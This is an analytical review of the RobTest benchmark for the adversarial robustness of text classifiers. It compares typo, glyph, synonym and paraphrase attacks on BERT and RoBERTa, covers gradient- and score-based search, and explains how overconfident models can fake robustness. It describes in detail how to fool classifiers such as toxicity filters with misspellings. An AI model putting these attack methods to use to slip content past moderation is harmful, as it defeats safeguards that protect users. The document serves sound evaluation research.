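RobTest's second criterion, a long history of research, favours changes that have appeared in many papers. Chen and colleagues had themselves complained that many of those papers ignored how people behave, but they collected no figures on how often users make each kind of change. A company with records of real messages could count the typing errors, unusual spellings and irrelevant additions in a sample and focus on the most common.

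Real messages often contain several changes at once. ROCKET combined broken words with distracting ones, whereas RobTest tests each dimension alone. This makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but it doesn't show whether a model that handles typing errors and distractions individually can also handle them together.

### One generator for a whole dimension

RobTest uses one generator per dimension, so a low score may be due to the generator rather than the kind of change. For synonyms, for example, Yoo and colleagues found that substitutes from HowNet fooled the same BERT classifier much more often than substitutes from WordNet. RobTest uses both databases, so how it mixes them could affect the score.

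Le and colleagues found that the choice of generator can change which model looks better. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on the three datasets of abusive comments, trying to make the models classify abusive texts as harmless. The table gives the range of success rates across the datasets, before any software cleaned up the text. A lower rate means a more robust model.

| Attack | Kind of change | BERT | RoBERTa |
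|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | look-alike characters | 50–68% | 38–52% |
| VIPER | accented characters | 1–13% | 99–100% |
| TextBugger | simulated misspellings | 76–94% | 72–87% |
| ANTHRO | human-written misspellings | 71–82% | 78–93% |

DeepWordBug, in this version, and VIPER both belong to RobTest's glyph dimension, but they would lead a tester to opposite conclusions. With DeepWordBug, RoBERTa appears more robust than BERT, while with VIPER, RoBERTa appears defenceless and BERT hardly affected. The difference probably comes from how the models prepare text rather than how well they understand language. This version of BERT ignores capital letters and removes accents before it processes a text, so most of VIPER's changes disappear. When Le and colleagues removed the accents for RoBERTa too, VIPER's success rate fell to between 5% and 17%.

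ANTHRO's advantage against RoBERTa has a similar cause. RoBERTa is case-sensitive, so it treats "democRATs" as a new word, while this version of BERT does not. A practical safeguard is to check beforehand how each model's software preprocesses the text, and to run two different generators in any dimension that will be used to choose between models.

### Realistic and unrealistic attacks

The choice of generator would matter less if a model's performance on artificial changes predicted its performance on realistic ones. The 2022 study by Dyrmishi and colleagues offers indirect evidence on this. They tested whether training on easily produced, unrealistic samples would protect a model against realistic attacks, but didn't compare models' scores under the two kinds of attack.

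They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on samples from either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. In their set-up DeepWordBug changed letters, as in "pKorly executed comedy". They counted its samples as unrealistic and those from the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS as realistic. The table shows the models' accuracy on PWWS samples, which none of the models had seen in training.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
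|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

Training on DeepWordBug helped, but training on TextFooler helped more on every dataset, even when the DeepWordBug training ran for 20 rounds instead of five. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested two systems that don't process text, and the results varied too much to support a general rule about artificial attacks. Unrealistic samples protected a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) just as well as realistic ones did. For a detector of malicious software, unrealistic samples raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.8%, while realistic ones raised it to 95.2%.

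Their labels also conflict with RobTest's. They called synonym attacks realistic because these are supposed to satisfy the four constraints proposed by Morris and colleagues, although TextFooler often breaks them. RobTest counts typing errors as realistic because people make them. The text experiment is therefore better evidence about differences between dimensions than about realism. Protection against one kind of change carried over only partly to another, which is a good reason to test typing errors and synonyms separately. Protection against TextFooler carried over well to PWWS, so a single generator may represent the synonym dimension better than the glyph dimension.

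The results from Le and colleagues come closer to a direct test of prediction. ANTHRO uses spellings that people had written, which are common in real comments, while VIPER's are rare. A tester who used only VIPER would expect attacks with altered spellings to fool BERT at most 13% of the time, but ANTHRO fooled the same model on 71% to 82% of the texts.

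## RobTest: what the tester may see, and average against worst case

Once a tester has generators for typing errors, synonyms and the other dimensions, they must still decide what information about the model a generator may use and how to turn the model's answers to many altered versions of a text into one score. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with RobTest, both choices affected the results far more than switching to a larger model did.

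### Three ways to choose which words to change

In the rule-based setting, the generator picks the words at random. The tester collects enough versions before running the model on them, so every model in a comparison can be tested on the same set, as in AdvGLUE.

In the score-based setting, the generator ranks the words by importance as TextFooler does, except that it hides each word behind a placeholder instead of deleting it. It then changes words in order of importance until enough of the text has changed. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking option at each step and doesn't go back to try other combinations. Chen and colleagues chose it because it gives good results in a reasonable time.

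In the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy", hiding "smart" might lower the model's confidence the most and hiding "sweet" the second most. A score-based generator allowed to change two words would then change "smart" and "sweet" every time, whereas a rule-based generator could pick any of the 36 pairs among the sentence's nine words. To rank the words, the score-based generator needs ten queries, one for the original sentence and one for each hidden word.

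The gradient-based setting ranks the words with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. The gradient at the original text can be misleading, because a very confident model hardly responds to tiny changes anywhere. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline, moves in a straight line to the real text and averages the gradient along the way:

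importance of w = (numbers for w − baseline numbers) × average gradient along the path

The method adds up the result over all the numbers that represent the word. Suppose that moving one word from its baseline (0) to its real value (1) raises the model's confidence along an S-shaped curve from 0.5 to 0.99995. The curve is almost flat at the end of the path, with a gradient of about 0.0005, so the word seems not to matter if we look only at that point. The average gradient over the whole path is about 0.5, which is how much the word added to the model's confidence.

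### Do gradients help?

In pilot experiments, Chen and colleagues found no advantage in ranking words by gradients, so their results cover only the rule-based and score-based settings. They give no figures for the pilots and call for more research on using gradients effectively. Their finding is not surprising for short texts, because hiding each word measures its effect directly and takes only about twenty queries for a film-review sentence, so a gradient-based estimate of the same ranking adds little.

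*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses gradients to steer the whole search, not only to rank words. Two of the researchers also worked on RobTest. Their attack, T-PGD, adapts a standard attack on image classifiers. It converts the text into numbers, adds a small random disturbance, and uses a masked language model's output layer to turn the result back into words. If the new text doesn't fool the evaluated model, T-PGD moves the numbers a little further in the direction that the gradient indicates and tries again. It continues from the disturbed numbers instead of the words they produced, so steps too small to change a word can add up until one changes. T-PGD takes its gradients from a separate BERT model and uses only the labels from the evaluated model.

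Against a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2, T-PGD succeeded on 94.8% of the reviews, compared with 93.5% for BERT-Attack, 87.3% for TextFooler and 77.0% for PWWS, all of which use confidence scores. T-PGD's lead over BERT-Attack was larger on AG's News, at 99.3% to 82.6%. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random noise of the same size, the success rate on SST-2 fell to 56.6%, so the direction of the steps mattered.

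The advantage is less clear when queries are counted. Against XLNet, another language model, T-PGD and BERT-Attack both succeeded on 97.3% of the SST-2 reviews, but T-PGD needed 211 queries per review and BERT-Attack 67. With a limit on its steps, T-PGD used about 90 queries and succeeded on 89.3%. T-PGD did produce better samples. Three judges gave 68% of its altered reviews the original label, against 48% for BERT-Attack and 92% for unaltered reviews. GBDA, another attack that uses gradients, succeeded on only 58.1% of the reviews against RoBERTa, so access to gradients doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

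These results don't contradict RobTest's pilot experiments, which used gradients only to decide which words to change. T-PGD also uses gradients to choose the replacements. That makes it hard to fit into RobTest, which tests one dimension at a time, because T-PGD can replace any word with any other.

### The scores for one model

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa, base and large, on SST-2, AG's News and Jigsaw, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. For each task they took 1,000 texts and generated at least 100 altered versions of each at every perturbation degree. With seven degrees from 0.05 to 0.6 and eleven test conditions, the rule-based setting alone requires at least 7.7 million altered texts per task. Testing that many is practical for a model the size of RoBERTa but would be expensive for a large commercial one.

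The table gives the final scores of RoBERTa-base on SST-2, where its clean accuracy was 95.3%. Each final score is a weighted average over the seven degrees, with the most weight on the lightest changes. Syntax has no score-based results.

| Condition | Rule-based, average | Rule-based, worst | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo, malicious | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |
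| Typo, general | 92.0 | 53.0 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| Glyph, malicious | 78.6 | 16.7 | 59.1 | 46.6 |
| Glyph, general | 91.4 | 52.8 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Phonetic, malicious | 78.4 | 20.9 | 72.8 | 46.4 |
| Phonetic, general | 86.8 | 44.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| Synonym | 85.3 | 29.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| Contextual | 90.4 | 42.2 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| Inflection | 93.9 | 88.2 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Syntax | 84.4 | 36.0 | – | – |
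| Distraction | 92.1 | 66.0 | 72.6 | 48.4 |

Chen and colleagues print a separate table for each condition, and the row names here are based on the assumption that those tables follow the order of the labels above them. The paper confirms this for the first table. The tenth table has no score-based results, which also fits this order, because a paraphraser rewrites the whole sentence and doesn't need a ranking of words.

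Wrong word endings hardly affected the model, but malicious changes to letters affected it severely. Testing only word endings would have missed this weakness, which supports testing each dimension separately. The rows are not strictly comparable, though, because a degree of 0.05 means 5% of the characters for malicious typos and 5% of the words for general ones.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model needs help with varied sentence structures and that nobody should rely on it for security-related tasks such as detecting hate speech. The conclusion about security follows from the malicious rows, at least for attackers willing to misspell words. The conclusion about sentence structure has weaker support. Syntax has the lowest rule-based average of the general conditions, but synonyms have a lower worst-case score, and badly written paraphrases may have caused some of the errors on syntax.

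### The same typos, 90.1% or 35.5%

At a degree of 0.05, a malicious typo generator changes two or three characters in the sentence about the romantic comedy. In the rule-based setting, RoBERTa-base scored 90.1% in the average case and 35.5% in the worst case at this degree. It classified about nine in ten altered reviews correctly, but for nearly two thirds of the reviews it misclassified at least one altered version.

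The worst-case score may look low next to the average, but it is surprisingly high. Suppose the model had the same 9.9% chance of failing on every version of every review, independently of the others. Its chance of classifying all 100 versions of a review correctly would be

0.901^100 ≈ 0.00003

Among 1,000 reviews, it would then be unlikely for even one to have no failures, yet about 355 had none. The failures must therefore cluster in certain reviews. In the 64.5% of reviews with at least one failure, the model got about 15% of the versions wrong on average. The model misclassified 4.7% of the reviews even before they were altered. If it also misclassified every version of those, they would account for nearly half of all the failures.

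This clustering matters to whoever uses the model. A company that counts satisfied customers may accept a few errors per hundred misspelt reviews. A moderator may care more about the reviews that never failed, because someone trying to get a comment past a filter can keep trying different misspellings. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that a slightly more persistent attacker will mislead the model.

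The average and worst-case scores can also rank results differently. With the same kind of typo, RoBERTa-base had a slightly lower average on Jigsaw than on SST-2 (89.3% against 90.1%) but a much higher worst-case score (54.6% against 35.5%). Within SST-2, distraction and general typos had almost the same average final score (92.1 and 92.0), but their worst-case scores were 66.0 and 53.0.

The average is also more informative when heavy changes push every model's worst-case score close to zero. With 30% of the characters changed, the two sizes of RoBERTa had worst-case scores of 0.4% and 0.2%, but their averages were still 65.5% and 68.9%. The average also becomes less informative as the changes get heavier. At a degree of 0.6, it was 54.4% for the smaller model and 56.6% for the larger one, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

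### How many versions to try

A worst-case score can't be interpreted without knowing how many versions of each text were tested. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each version of a text, independently, the text has about a 90% chance of passing a test with 10 versions, but only about a 37% chance with 100.

| Versions tested | Chance that all are correct | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|
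| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

This text usually counts as robust when tested with ten versions and almost never does with a thousand, while the expected average stays at 99%. To compare worst-case scores, a tester should therefore use the same number of versions for every model and report that number. Chen and colleagues give the number only as "at least 100", so some texts may have had more.

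The number of different versions can also vary between dimensions. If a 20-word review has ten words that can change their endings, with two other forms each, there are only 20 ways to change one word. A hundred versions must then include many repeats, whereas random typing errors offer thousands of possibilities. This may be one reason why inflection's worst-case score was as high as 90.2% at the lowest degree. It can't be the main reason, because the score was still 83.4% at a degree of 0.6, where the changes can combine in many more ways.

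Invalid samples are also a problem for large budgets. If 1% of a generator's versions change a text's meaning, they can lower the average score by at most about one point. But with a hundred versions per text, 63% of texts would have at least one such version, and a model that answered correctly for the new meaning would fail all of those texts in the worst-case score.

### The better-informed attack found fewer failures

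As one would expect, the score-based attack, which uses the model's confidence, lowers the average-case score more than the rule-based attack, which makes changes at random, but it lowers the worst-case score less. For malicious typos at a degree of 0.05, the average-case score was 71.7% in the score-based setting and 90.1% in the rule-based one, while the worst-case scores were 66.3% and 35.5%. In the final scores, the same reversal appears in nine of the ten conditions that have both settings.

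Chen and colleagues suggest that score-based attacks only change certain important words, which limits the search. In the example above, if the ranking puts "smart" and "sweet" first, all 100 versions will contain errors in those two words. A random generator that changes two words per version has a 94% chance of changing that pair at least once in 100 attempts, and it will also try most of the other 35 pairs. The model may handle misspellings of "smart" and "sweet" but fail on an unexpected combination, such as "playful" and "comedy". Hiding a word is also different from misspelling it, so the word that matters most when hidden isn't always the one that does the most harm when misspelled.

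The scores are consistent with this explanation. In the score-based setting, the model misclassified at least one version of 33.7% of the reviews, and it got about 84% of the versions of those reviews wrong. In the rule-based setting, it got about 15% of the versions wrong for reviews with at least one failure. The hundred score-based versions of a review were apparently so alike that they tended to succeed or fail together, so testing all of them revealed little more than testing a few.

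Distraction is the exception, with final worst-case scores of 48.4 in the score-based setting and 66.0 in the rule-based one. Its generator adds text at the end instead of changing existing words, so a ranking doesn't restrict it to the same few places.

Any test can miss failures, so a worst-case score is only an upper limit on the share of texts that would survive every possible change of that size. If only 35.5% of the reviews survive random typos, the true share can't be higher. The score-based result of 66.3% therefore doesn't mean that the model is safer from an informed attacker. The lower of two worst-case scores is the better estimate, and a tester with both sets of versions can improve on it by counting only the reviews that survive both.

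Combining attacks can fool a model on many more texts than a single attack does. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* ran TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and an improved genetic attack on four models trained on SST-2. Individually, the attacks fooled the models on 61% to 85% of the texts the models had classified correctly. Together, they fooled each model on 96% to 98%. The study also ranked texts by the smallest change that TextFooler and BAE each needed to fool a model. The two rankings were barely correlated (0.03 to 0.17), so a text that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

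The attacks fail on the same texts more often than they would by chance. Multiplying the four failure rates against BERT predicts that 0.3% of the texts would survive all four attacks, and 3.9% did. A few texts therefore seem to be robust in general. But many of the successful attacks probably produced invalid samples, as human checks of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE found, and combining attacks also combines their mistakes.

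To measure the worst case, a tester should pool as many different valid versions as possible. The rule-based average is the better guide to ordinary use, because people don't aim their typing errors at the words a model relies on. The score-based average measures only how often the model fails when every error falls on an important word.

### Is the larger model more robust?

Chen and colleagues report that RoBERTa-large was consistently more robust than RoBERTa-base on SST-2. Their figures support this, as the larger model did better on all 42 final scores (four for each of ten conditions and two for syntax). Its lead ranged from 0.7 points, for the rule-based average on inflection, to 10.6, for the worst case on malicious phonetic changes.

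They offer two possible explanations. Larger models may rely less on superficial patterns in the training data, or their better accuracy on ordinary texts may carry over to unusual ones. The second doesn't seem enough to explain the SST-2 results, where the models' accuracies on ordinary texts differed by only 0.6 points (95.3% and 95.9%) but their worst-case scores often differed by five points or more.

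The pattern is less consistent on Jigsaw. The larger model did better on 36 of the 42 scores, but the smaller one was slightly better on three of the four measures for malicious typos.

| Malicious typos on Jigsaw | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, average | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Rule-based, worst | 40.5 | 39.3 |
| Score-based, average | 76.3 | 75.3 |
| Score-based, worst | 64.0 | 66.2 |

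These differences are too small to show that the smaller model is better. With 1,000 texts, a worst-case score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of texts alone. Many of the larger model's leads on Jigsaw are also too small to be conclusive, often only a point or two. Clean accuracy again differed by 0.6 points, so the same small gap accompanied a large difference in robustness on one task and almost none on another. Someone choosing between two models should test them on the task the chosen model will perform.

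On AG's News, the larger model led by 13.4 points in the rule-based worst case for malicious typos (61.1 against 47.7), but some of the published figures for this dataset can't be right. In several conditions the score-based worst-case score is higher than the average. That is impossible if both come from the same versions, because a model can't classify all versions of a text correctly more often than it classifies the typical version correctly. The smaller model's scores for syntax also repeat its SST-2 scores exactly, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error. Testers can quickly catch such mistakes in their own results by checking that the worst case never exceeds the average.

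### When overconfidence looks like robustness

Another weakness of the score-based setting is that it needs confidence scores that vary from one text to another, and some models give almost the same score to every text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that such a model can appear up to three times as robust as it is.

A classifier first calculates a number called a logit for each label and then converts the logits into confidences. With two labels, whose logits are a and b, the confidence in the first is

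e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

T is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature makes the model more confident and a higher one makes it less so, but neither changes its answer, because dividing both logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger.

Suppose a model's logits for "Perfect performance by the actor" are 4 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The table shows word importance if removing "perfect" lowers the "positive" logit to 1 and removing "actor" lowers it to 3.8.

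| Text | Logits | Confidence, T = 1 | Importance | Confidence, T = 0.05 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 4 and 0 | 0.982 | – | 1.0000000 | – |
| Without "perfect" | 1 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.251 | 1.0000000 | 0.0000000 |
| Without "actor" | 3.8 and 0 | 0.978 | 0.004 | 1.0000000 | 0.0000000 |

At the normal temperature, "perfect" is clearly the word to attack. At a temperature of 0.05, the model's confidence without "perfect" is lower by only about 0.000000002, a difference lost to rounding in the usual computer arithmetic. Every word then has an importance of zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. The search also can't measure which substitutes bring it closer to success, although it can still detect one that happens to flip the label. A very high temperature causes similar trouble by pushing all the confidences towards 50%.

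The tester can fix this by reversing the scaling. At a temperature of 0.05, the logits for the full sentence are effectively 80 and 0, and dividing them by 20 restores the original 4 and 0. A tester who doesn't know the right divisor can calibrate the model by finding the temperature at which its confidences best fit a set of labelled texts. The tester then runs the attack on the rescaled model and tries the resulting samples on the model under test.

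*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests this on DeBERTa models trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy on unaltered reviews and under four attacks. DDi-AT is a training method from image recognition that is meant to make models more robust.

| Model | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
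| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| The same, with confidence raised | 89.0 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| The same, after calibration | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| DDi-AT | 87.9 | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi-AT, after calibration | 87.9 | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

The second row is the clearest evidence. The researchers changed only the temperature, which left the model's answer to every text the same, yet its accuracy under TextFooler tripled. Calibration returned that accuracy to its original level. The effect was similar for RoBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.0% to 53.6%. It was larger on AG's News, where DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 84.8%.

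The DDi-AT results show that this can happen by accident. The model trained with DDi-AT had an average confidence of 99.97% on unaltered reviews, compared with 97.08% after ordinary training. The researchers traced the difference to a step that rescales every gradient to the same length during training, and confidence returned to normal when they left it out. Adding the step to ordinary training raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%, but accuracy fell to 18.8% after calibration. A developer could easily have published either gain as a successful defence.

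Simple calibration was less effective for a model whose confidence was always close to 50%, lowering its accuracy under DeepWordBug only from 32.2% to 31.5%. Searching directly for the temperature at which the attack works best lowered it to 22.0%, but this requires running the attack many times. Reusing samples generated against another model is not a good enough check either. DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5% on the samples TextFooler generated against the ordinary model, far above the 18.4% measured after calibration.

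Some gains remain after calibration. Training with a temperature of 200, combined with the same gradient step, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and under DeepWordBug from 21.1% to 35.2%, measured after calibration. Clean accuracy fell by one point. Unlike a temperature applied afterwards, which only changes the model's confidence scores, the training temperature affects what the model learns.

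Overconfidence doesn't affect RobTest's rule-based scores, because they depend only on the model's labels. If a new training method improves a model's score-based results but not its rule-based ones, the improvement may come from overconfidence, and testers should calibrate the model before believing it. Chen and colleagues don't report calibrating their models, but overconfidence can't explain RoBERTa-large's lead on SST-2, because it also led on every rule-based score.

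## RobTest: using the amount of change to discount invalid samples

All of RobTest's scores count a change in the model's predicted label as an error, even if the alteration has changed the right answer, which happens often. When Chen and colleagues had annotators judge samples from three typical attacks, only 25.5% were valid for a contextual attack, 20.0% for a synonym attack and 31.5% for a typing-error attack. RobTest keeps the doubtful samples but gives less weight to scores on heavily altered texts, assuming that the original label is less likely to still be correct when more of the text has changed.

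### Why one threshold can't suit every kind of change

Two earlier toolkits, OpenAttack and TextFlint, apply a limit on embedding similarity to every kind of change. Other filters use perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Misspelt words raise perplexity, while changing "love" to "hate" barely affects it. A threshold loose enough to accept typing errors will therefore also accept many reversals of meaning, and tightening it will reject the typing errors first.

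Similarity scores are also only estimates. Morris and colleagues report that on a standard sentence-similarity benchmark, the encoder used by TextFooler has a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT trained for the task. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a new encoder as a better filter. It uses human ratings to compare the encoder with two existing measures, because the attack success rate does not show how well a filter works. Even with a better encoder, typing errors and synonyms would probably need different thresholds.

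### Three formulas for the amount of change

The perturbation degree runs from 0 to 1, and RobTest calculates it in three ways. For malicious changes to characters (typo, glyph and phonetic), the formula is

degree = character edits ÷ characters in the original

The number of edits is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Typing "adn" for "and" counts as two edits, although it is a single typo.

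The general versions of the same three dimensions allow one edit per word, so RobTest counts words instead. It does the same for synonyms, contextual substitutes and inflections:

degree = changed words ÷ words in the original

For syntax and distraction, it compares the embeddings of the two whole texts:

degree = 1 − cosine similarity of the embeddings

The amount of change that a degree of 0.1 allows therefore depends on the formula. The sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." has nine words and 51 characters, including spaces and punctuation. The table shows roughly how much change each formula allows in this sentence at that degree.

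| Condition | Change to the sentence at a degree of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Malicious typo, glyph or phonetic | five character edits, anywhere |
| General typo, glyph or phonetic | one character in one word |
| Synonym, contextual or inflection | one whole word |
| Syntax or distraction | any rewriting or addition that leaves a similarity of 0.9 |

These differences distort comparisons between dimensions. At a degree of 0.1 on SST-2, RoBERTa-base had an average-case score of 84.5% with malicious typos and 93.4% with general ones, but the malicious generator made about five times as many edits. To make five edits to this sentence, the general generator has to change five of the nine words, a degree of about 0.56. At 0.6, the model's score with general typos was 79.4%, slightly worse than with malicious typos at 0.1. This comparison is rough because it relies on the word lengths in one sentence,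 but it suggests that much of the gap between the two final scores (92.0 and 82.7) comes from how RobTest counts changes.

The formula for whole sentences has another weakness, because it relies on the kind of embedding similarity that Chen and colleagues reject as a filter. If the encoder gives a high similarity to an altered text with the opposite meaning, that text gets a low degree and its result counts heavily. In the example from SNLI in which two men sitting down became two women "standing down", the Universal Sentence Encoder gave a similarity of 0.93. RobTest uses a different encoder, but the same similarity would give a degree of only 0.07.

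The published syntax results also need checking because most of RoBERTa-base's scores on SST-2 reappear in its results for AG's News. The larger model's scores don't repeat in this way. Whatever the cause, the scores aren't a reliable way to compare how the smaller model handles syntax on the two datasets until someone reruns the test.

A generator may also be unable to make as many changes as the tester requests. As the degree rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the average-case score fell from 84.5% to 54.4% for malicious typos, but only from 76.3% to 75.4% for malicious phonetic changes. Six times as many misspellings would normally lower the score more than that. The generator probably ran out of spellings that sounded right, so the texts labelled 0.6 may have changed little more than those labelled 0.1. Synonym scores also level off, at about 75% from a degree of 0.3. Chen and colleagues don't report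 the degrees that the samples actually reached. A tester should record these alongside the requested degrees.

### How seven scores become one

RobTest combines the scores for a dimension with an exponentially weighted moving average, which starts with the most heavily altered texts and works towards the lightest. Let θ₁ be the score at a degree of 0.6, θ₂ the score at 0.5, and so on to θ₇ at 0.05. The published formula begins with V₁ = θ₁ and then repeats one step:

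Vₜ = β × Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) × θₜ

The final score is V₇. At each step, the formula multiplies everything it has accumulated by β and adds the next score with a weight of 1 − β. Written out in full, this gives

V₇ = β⁶θ₁ + β⁵(1 − β)θ₂ + β⁴(1 − β)θ₃ + … + β(1 − β)θ₆ + (1 − β)θ₇

Chen and colleagues set β to 0.5, so each step takes the mean of the running value and the next score. The table shows the calculation for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, using its average-case scores for malicious typos in the rule-based setting.

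| Degree | Weight | Score | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/64 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.5 | 1/64 | 56.9 | 55.7 |
| 0.4 | 1/32 | 60.6 | 58.1 |
| 0.3 | 1/16 | 65.5 | 61.8 |
| 0.2 | 1/8 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.1 | 1/4 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
| 0.05 | 1/2 | 90.1 | 83.1 |

The formula gives 83.1, but the paper reports 82.7. The calculation gives 82.7 if it starts from zero instead of θ₁, which makes the first running value 27.2 (half of 54.4).

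An odd result on AG's News has the same explanation. RoBERTa-base's average-case scores for inflection were 94.7 at six degrees and 94.6 at the seventh, but the printed final score is 94.0, and a weighted average cannot be lower than all the numbers that go into it. If the calculation starts from zero, the weights add up to only 127/128, and 127/128 of 94.7 is 94.0. The software that produced the figures therefore probably started from zero.

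At β = 0.5, the error is small and affects every model in nearly the same way. A model that answered everything correctly would score 99.2 instead of 100. At β = 0.8, the same model would score 79.0, so anyone who changes β should first correct the starting value.

The paper's advice on choosing β is also backwards. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily altered texts, which they consider essential when the stakes are high. But the lightest degree of change has a weight of 1 − β, so a smaller β gives more weight to lightly altered texts. With the published formula and the scores in the table, β = 0.2 gives a final score of 88.5 and β = 0.8 gives 70.6. A tester who followed the advice for a high-stakes task would choose the smaller value and make the model look more robust.

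The choice of degrees matters almost as much. The instructions for THUNLP's toolkit give a default range of 0.1 to 0.6, which omits the paper's 0.05. Without 0.05, the score at 0.1 accounts for more than half of the total weight, and the published formula gives 76.1 for malicious typos instead of 83.1. Final scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same degrees, β and starting value.

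### What the annotators accepted

Chen and colleagues had three annotators check whether heavier changes produce more invalid samples. For each condition and degree, the annotators judged 50 samples that had fooled a model. They saw the original text, its label and the altered text, and accepted a sample if it was valid by RobTest's definition and not hard to understand. The table shows the percentage of samples that a majority accepted.

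| Condition | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo, malicious | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Glyph, malicious | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 |
| Phonetic, malicious | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Typo, general | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Glyph, general | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phonetic, general | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Synonym | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Contextual | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
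| Inflection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Syntax | – | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Distraction | 98 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 64 |

Validity never rises as the degree of change increases, which supports the assumption behind RobTest's weights. But the kind of change matters more than the amount. Only 44% of the synonym samples were valid even at the lightest degree, whereas 98% of the malicious phonetic samples were still valid at 0.8. RobTest uses the same weights for both. For synonyms, half the final score therefore comes from a degree at which most of the successful samples were invalid. For phonetic changes, results at 0.5 and 0.6 add almost nothing to the score, although the annotations give no reason to doubt them.

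The annotators may have been too generous about misspellings. Someone who has just read the original can decode a garbled version that would puzzle a new reader. Their standard also seems looser than the paper's. The paper's examples of invalid samples include a version of the "I love the way" review with errors in seven of its 22 words, including "cances", "grwat" and "pay5". Each misspelled word contains one error, which makes it a general typo sample with a degree of 0.32, but the annotators accepted all 50 general typo samples at a degree of 0.3.

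The annotations also cover only samples that fooled a model. A word swap that reverses a review's meaning is more likely than a harmless one to change the model's answer, so invalid samples are probably more common among successful attacks than among all altered texts. The table therefore shows how far to trust a failure, but not what share of a generator's whole output is valid.

### Correcting a score for invalid samples

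At a degree of 0.3, RoBERTa-base had almost the same average-case score on SST-2 for synonyms (75.3%) as for malicious phonetic changes (75.6%). Its clean accuracy was 95.3%, so the drops were 20.0 and 19.7 points. According to the annotators, 20% of the successful synonym samples were valid, compared with 100% of the phonetic ones. Multiplying each drop by the valid share leaves

synonym: 20.0 × 0.20 = 4.0 points

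malicious phonetic: 19.7 × 1.00 = 19.7 points

The two scores looked the same, but most of the synonym failures were probably not real errors. The table shows the same calculation for every condition, starting with the largest original drops.

| Condition at a degree of 0.3 | Average-case score | Drop | Valid share | Drop left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyph, malicious | 57.8 | 37.5 | 94% | 35.3 |
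| Typo, malicious | 65.5 | 29.8 | 26% | 7.7 |
| Synonym | 75.3 | 20.0 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Phonetic, malicious | 75.6 | 19.7 | 100% | 19.7 |
| Syntax | 77.0 | 18.3 | 6% | 1.1 |
| Phonetic, general | 77.4 | 17.9 | 100% | 17.9 |
| Glyph, general | 87.1 | 8.2 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Distraction | 88.5 | 6.8 | 94% | 6.4 |
| Contextual | 88.6 | 6.7 | 32% | 2.1 |
| Typo, general | 89.0 | 6.3 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Inflection | 94.1 | 1.2 | 100% | 1.2 |

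The correction would change a developer's priorities. Chen and colleagues advise improving how the model handles sentence structure, but the drop for syntax goes from fifth-largest to smallest once corrected. The four largest drops now come from look-alike and sound-alike spellings.

The calculation assumes that the annotated samples are typical of the model's failures in this test, although the paper doesn't specify which dataset, model or access setting they came from. It also assumes that the reviews the model misclassified before any change stayed misclassified, so that the drop equals the share of reviews it misclassified only after they were altered. Because the sample is small, with ten valid samples out of 50, the true share of valid samples could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. That would leave a drop of between 2.2 and 6.6 points for synonyms, still far below the phonetic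 result.

More seriously, the calculation counts every invalid sample as a pass. Suppose a generator makes 100 altered texts, the model fails on 20, and only four of those 20 texts are valid. The model has made four real errors, but its error rate depends on how many of the other 80 texts were valid.

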